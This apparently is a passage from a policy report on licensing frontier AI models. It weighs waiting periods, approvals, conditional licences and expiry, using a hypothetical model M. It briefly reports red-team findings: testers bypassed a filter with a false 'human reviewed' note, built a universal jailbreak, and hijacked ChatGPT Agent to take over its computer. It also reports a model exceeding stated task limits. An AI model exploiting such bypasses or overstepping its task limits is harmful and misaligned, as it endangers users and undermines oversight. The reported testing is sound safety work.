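| Ordinary test (catches 80%, wrongly flags 10%) | 4 | 1 | 9.5 |
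| Same access, stricter pass mark (95%, 30%) | 4.75 | 0.25 | 28.5 |
| Better access (95%, 5%) | 4.75 | 0.25 | 4.75 |

Let *L* be the average harm from releasing an unsafe model and *D* the average loss from delaying a safe one. Compared with no test, the ordinary test prevents 4*L* of harm but causes 9.5*D* of loss, so it is worthwhile if *L* is more than about 2.4 times *D*. The stricter pass mark prevents another 0.75*L* but causes another 19*D*, so it is worth adopting only if *L* is more than about 25 times *D*. A regulator could reasonably use the stricter mark when testing whether a model helps users with pathogens, and the ordinary one when testing whether it helps with petty fraud.

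Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat applied the same reasoning to drug trials in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (2019). Regulators conventionally accept a 2.5% chance that a useless drug will pass a trial. By the paper's calculations, the best figure for pancreatic cancer was about 24% to 28%, because the disease is usually fatal and had few treatments, so patients had little to lose. For prostate cancer it was only 1.2% to 1.5%.

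*L* and *D* also help in choosing between a waiting period and official approval. The two rules differ most when reviews run late. Suppose the authority finishes only 80 of the 100 reviews on time, and the 20 late ones include one unsafe model. A waiting rule lets all 20 go on sale untested, while an approval rule holds them until they are reviewed. Approval therefore delays 19 more safe models, but it prevents 0.8 unsafe releases on average, because the test would catch the unsafe model 80% of the time. Approval is the better rule if *L* is more than about 24 times *D*. Hiring enough reviewers to finish on time would remove most of the difference between the rules.

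It also matters how common unsafe models are. If only one model in 100 were unsafe, the ordinary test would delay about 12 safe models for each unsafe one it stopped. This is a good reason to apply strict rules only to the models most likely to be dangerous.

### Model M under each rule

Under notify and proceed, M's company could send the authority the evaluator's report and release M on 1 March anyway. The authority would then have to build a case while partners were already using M.

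Under a 30-day waiting rule, the company would have had to notify the authority by 30 January. The evaluator's report would arrive with 17 days left, enough time for the authority to object and perhaps for the company to repair the filters and have the evaluator repeat its 300 attempts. But if the report came on 5 March, M would already have been released. The law should therefore let the authority pause the waiting period when essential evidence is missing, but limit how often it can do so, to keep the waiting rule from becoming an approval rule in effect.

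If M needed official approval, the company would have to show that the repaired filters worked, and the launch date would depend on how quickly officials answered. With a signature rule, the evaluator could refuse to sign until the repeat test was clean. That might be the fastest route to a safe release, provided the company could not take M to a more lenient evaluator.

The stakes help determine which pass mark to use. If M were expected to bring in half of the company's $300 million annual revenue, a month's delay would cost about $12.5 million in sales. By the calculation above, the stricter pass mark would then be worthwhile if an unsafe release did more than about $320 million of damage on average. The 2024 attack on Change Healthcare, an American company that processes medical payments, cost its owner more than $2 billion, so a one-in-six chance that an unsafe release would lead to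 an attack that costly would justify the stricter pass mark.

For M, a waiting period that the authority can pause seems the best choice, because the company runs M on its own servers and could restrict it if the authority made a mistake. If the company planned to publish M's weights, requiring official approval would be better, since nobody could reverse the release.

### What outside tests have changed so far

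The best-documented effect of outside testing is that developers fix their safeguards. UK AISI began testing OpenAI's protections against biological misuse in May 2025, before the company launched ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) mentions more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. Some led to changes in the product and others to further training of the filters. One set of faults let harmful material pass in or out without triggering the filters.

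Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar work by government testers, who got past an early filter by adding a false note that a human had reviewed the material. They also built a universal jailbreak that led Anthropic to redesign its safeguards instead of fixing only that fault.

CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, but its staff found two security flaws in the released product. By combining the flaws with an attack that hijacked the AI agent, they could take over the computer the agent was using, and this worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. A rule requiring approval before every change would have left users exposed for longer.

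The companies wrote these accounts and chose what to include. NIST confirms that the testing led to improvements but refers readers to the companies' posts for details. The accounts are good evidence that outside testers find real faults, but they do not show how many faults developers did not fix.

GPT-5.6 is the clearest case of a release that waited for government testing. After the limited launch on 26 June 2026, CAISI tested the model further while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). OpenAI then scheduled the public release for 9 July, 13 days after the limited launch, as Holmberg (2026) reported in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*. The government did not publish CAISI's findings, so it is impossible to say whether the delay made anyone safer.

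Developers made most of the other known decisions to delay models in 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company delayed parts of Astra's development and release by several weeks, after concluding that the model might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human guidance. OpenAI planned to offer the most advanced hacking abilities only to a small group of testers at first. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that in late September the company decided not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests revealed worrying autonomous behaviour.

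On 30 November Anthropic delayed its latest model by six weeks and limited its employees' use of it, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Dario Amodei said the delay could last longer if the safeguards were not good enough by January, and suggested that Congress could let a federal standards body decide when developers must pause.

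These delays suggest that developers will not always put sales first, but they offer less reassurance about what a company would do if its main competitor refused to wait. Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, welcomed OpenAI's September decision but said such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process (quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*).

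Clear cases of a developer overruling an outside evaluator are hard to find, partly because evaluators seldom give a yes or no. When Apollo Research did advise against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic released a later version instead. The closest case is GPT-5.5. UK AISI found a universal jailbreak after six hours of expert work, and OpenAI said it had fixed the problem. UK AISI could not properly test the final version, but OpenAI released it anyway. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) objects that the public had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked, while accepting that it may have. A rule requiring the evaluator to repeat the tests the model had failed would have shown whether the fix worked, probably within days.

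A finding can also have no effect because nobody has defined what would be too dangerous. UK AISI found that GPT-6 Astra sometimes went beyond the limits of its task even when testers had stated them explicitly, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI released the model, and without an agreed threshold the finding counted as neither a pass nor a failure.

Under voluntary testing, a developer can also avoid an unwelcome result by not submitting the model. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to give UK AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before release (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*), a few weeks after the institute published its account of Mythos 5 attacking real targets. The reported American request to test models first may explain the decision better than a wish to avoid another unwelcome result, though the timing looks bad. The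 institute later tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that OpenAI might also withhold models from the institute.

### Conditions, expiry and retesting

An authority does not have to choose between banning a model and allowing everything. Anthropic already sells the same underlying model in two forms. Fable 5.1, the public version, blocks some biology and cybersecurity work that vetted researchers can do with Mythos 5.1. A conditional approval would make limits of this kind binding. For M, the authority might require the company to:

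- keep M on its own servers and not publish the weights;
- use filters at least as strong as those in the repeat test;
- check the identity of customers who want to retrain M;
- report any successful attack that used M within 72 hours.

Each condition should respond to something the evaluator found or could not check. The evaluator then has to test M with the conditions in place, because a filter that seems sound in design may fail in use. Ziosi and colleagues describe this as a cycle in which the developer adds safeguards and reassesses the risk until it is acceptable, or halts the release or recalls the model. They also note that the European code requires a safety margin to allow for weak elicitation, later improvements in the model and users who bypass its safeguards, but that companies often omit it.

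An approval applies to a particular combination of model, tools and safeguards, since new tools could make M dangerous without any change to its weights. American drug law offers a sensible way to deal with changes. A company needs approval before it makes a major change to how it manufactures a drug. It may make some moderate changes after 30 days' notice, can strengthen a safety warning at once, and lists minor changes in a yearly report. A similar scheme for M might look like this:

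| Change to M | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| Stronger filters or a security repair | Make the change at once and tell the authority |
| New tools, such as internet access | Give 30 days' notice and test the dangers the tools could add |
| Weaker filters or substantial retraining | Obtain a new evaluation before release |
| No change by the company, but someone publishes a jailbreak that works on M | Report it, repair the filters and repeat the relevant tests |

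Requiring a full evaluation only after substantial retraining would answer the complaint that licensing delays corrections. The developer should not decide alone what counts as substantial. A practical test would be to rerun a small set of the original tasks after every update and require a full evaluation if the results changed by more than an agreed amount.

Approvals should also expire, perhaps after a year, even if the model hasn't changed. Users discover better ways to get results from old models, and a result from 2027 may be a poor guide to what M could do with the software of 2029. Expiry also puts the burden of proof back on the developer. Without it, the regulator has to make the case for withdrawal, as the FDA did with the drug Makena. The FDA approved Makena in 2011 to prevent premature birth, on early evidence and on condition that the company ran a further trial. That trial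 found no benefit in 2019, but the FDA did not manage to withdraw approval until 2023. If the approval had expired automatically, the company would have had to argue for keeping the drug on sale.

### Objections to licensing

Licensing may help the largest firms. A month's delay could threaten the survival of M's company, which depends heavily on one product, but a company with ten products would barely notice. Large developers can also gain from supporting regulation. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* calls for the federal government to lead testing of the most advanced systems under a single national regime. This may be good policy, but a company that already works closely with CAISI would find the regime easier to satisfy than a newcomer would.

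Regulators can reduce this problem without abandoning the tests by exempting models far from the frontier, charging fees in proportion to revenue and giving small companies free technical help. The FDA, for example, waives its fee for a small company's first drug application. Firm deadlines probably matter more to small companies than low fees do, because a fee waiver doesn't make up for lost time.

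A more serious objection is that officials could abuse their power to demand the kind of concessions that the James Madison Institute fears. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) criticises the June order as part of a style of government that relies on broad executive discretion. Such abuse is easier under an approval rule, because an official who wants something from a company can pressure it by doing nothing. Under a waiting rule, the official must object openly and give reasons that a court can examine.

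A well-drafted licensing law could leave officials with less discretion than they had in June 2026, when they forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. It could require the published criteria, deadlines and written reasons that the present arrangement lacks, and provide a quick appeal to judges with technical advisers. But a government that ignores informal limits may ignore legal ones too, so the law would constrain officials only to the extent that courts could enforce it.

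Critics also fear that development will move abroad. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that American limits on releases could slow innovation and help Chinese competitors sell their models overseas. A developer could not avoid a rule by moving its headquarters if the rule applied to every model sold in the country. China also makes its own companies wait before they offer chatbots to the public. Anthropic proposed in 2024 that countries recognise one another's tests so that developers would not have to repeat the same evaluation in each market.

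The longer a delay, the more it would help competitors. In April 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek estimated that its new model was three to six months behind the leading ones, according to Transformer. A 30-day wait would use up between a sixth and a third of that lead if Chinese developers did not wait as well. A review as long as the FDA's would use up all of it. The objection is therefore strong against slow approval but fairly weak against a short waiting period. Neither rule would do much about foreign open-weight models, which people can download regardless of the law.

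The last objection is that a pass may make people less careful. In the example of 100 models, the test cut the share of unsafe models from 5% to 1.2%, but customers might treat the models that passed as if the share were zero. Ziosi and colleagues give a similar warning about safety cases, which cannot rule out dangers nobody has thought of. Andrea Baronchelli, a professor at City St George's, University of London, told the Science Media Centre that testing AI agents one at a time does not always predict how they will behave in groups. A hospital that bought M because it had passed might run 50 copies together, though no evaluator had tested copies together.

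Clear reports would help, but many customers will never read them. More importantly, a pass should not protect the developer from lawsuits. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that FDA approval of a high-risk medical device blocks most claims under state law that the device was unsafe, but in 2009 it held that approval of a drug's label did not block a claim that the label's warning was inadequate. The approach to drug labels suits AI better, because the developer will usually learn about a new danger before the authority does and should have a reason to act on it.
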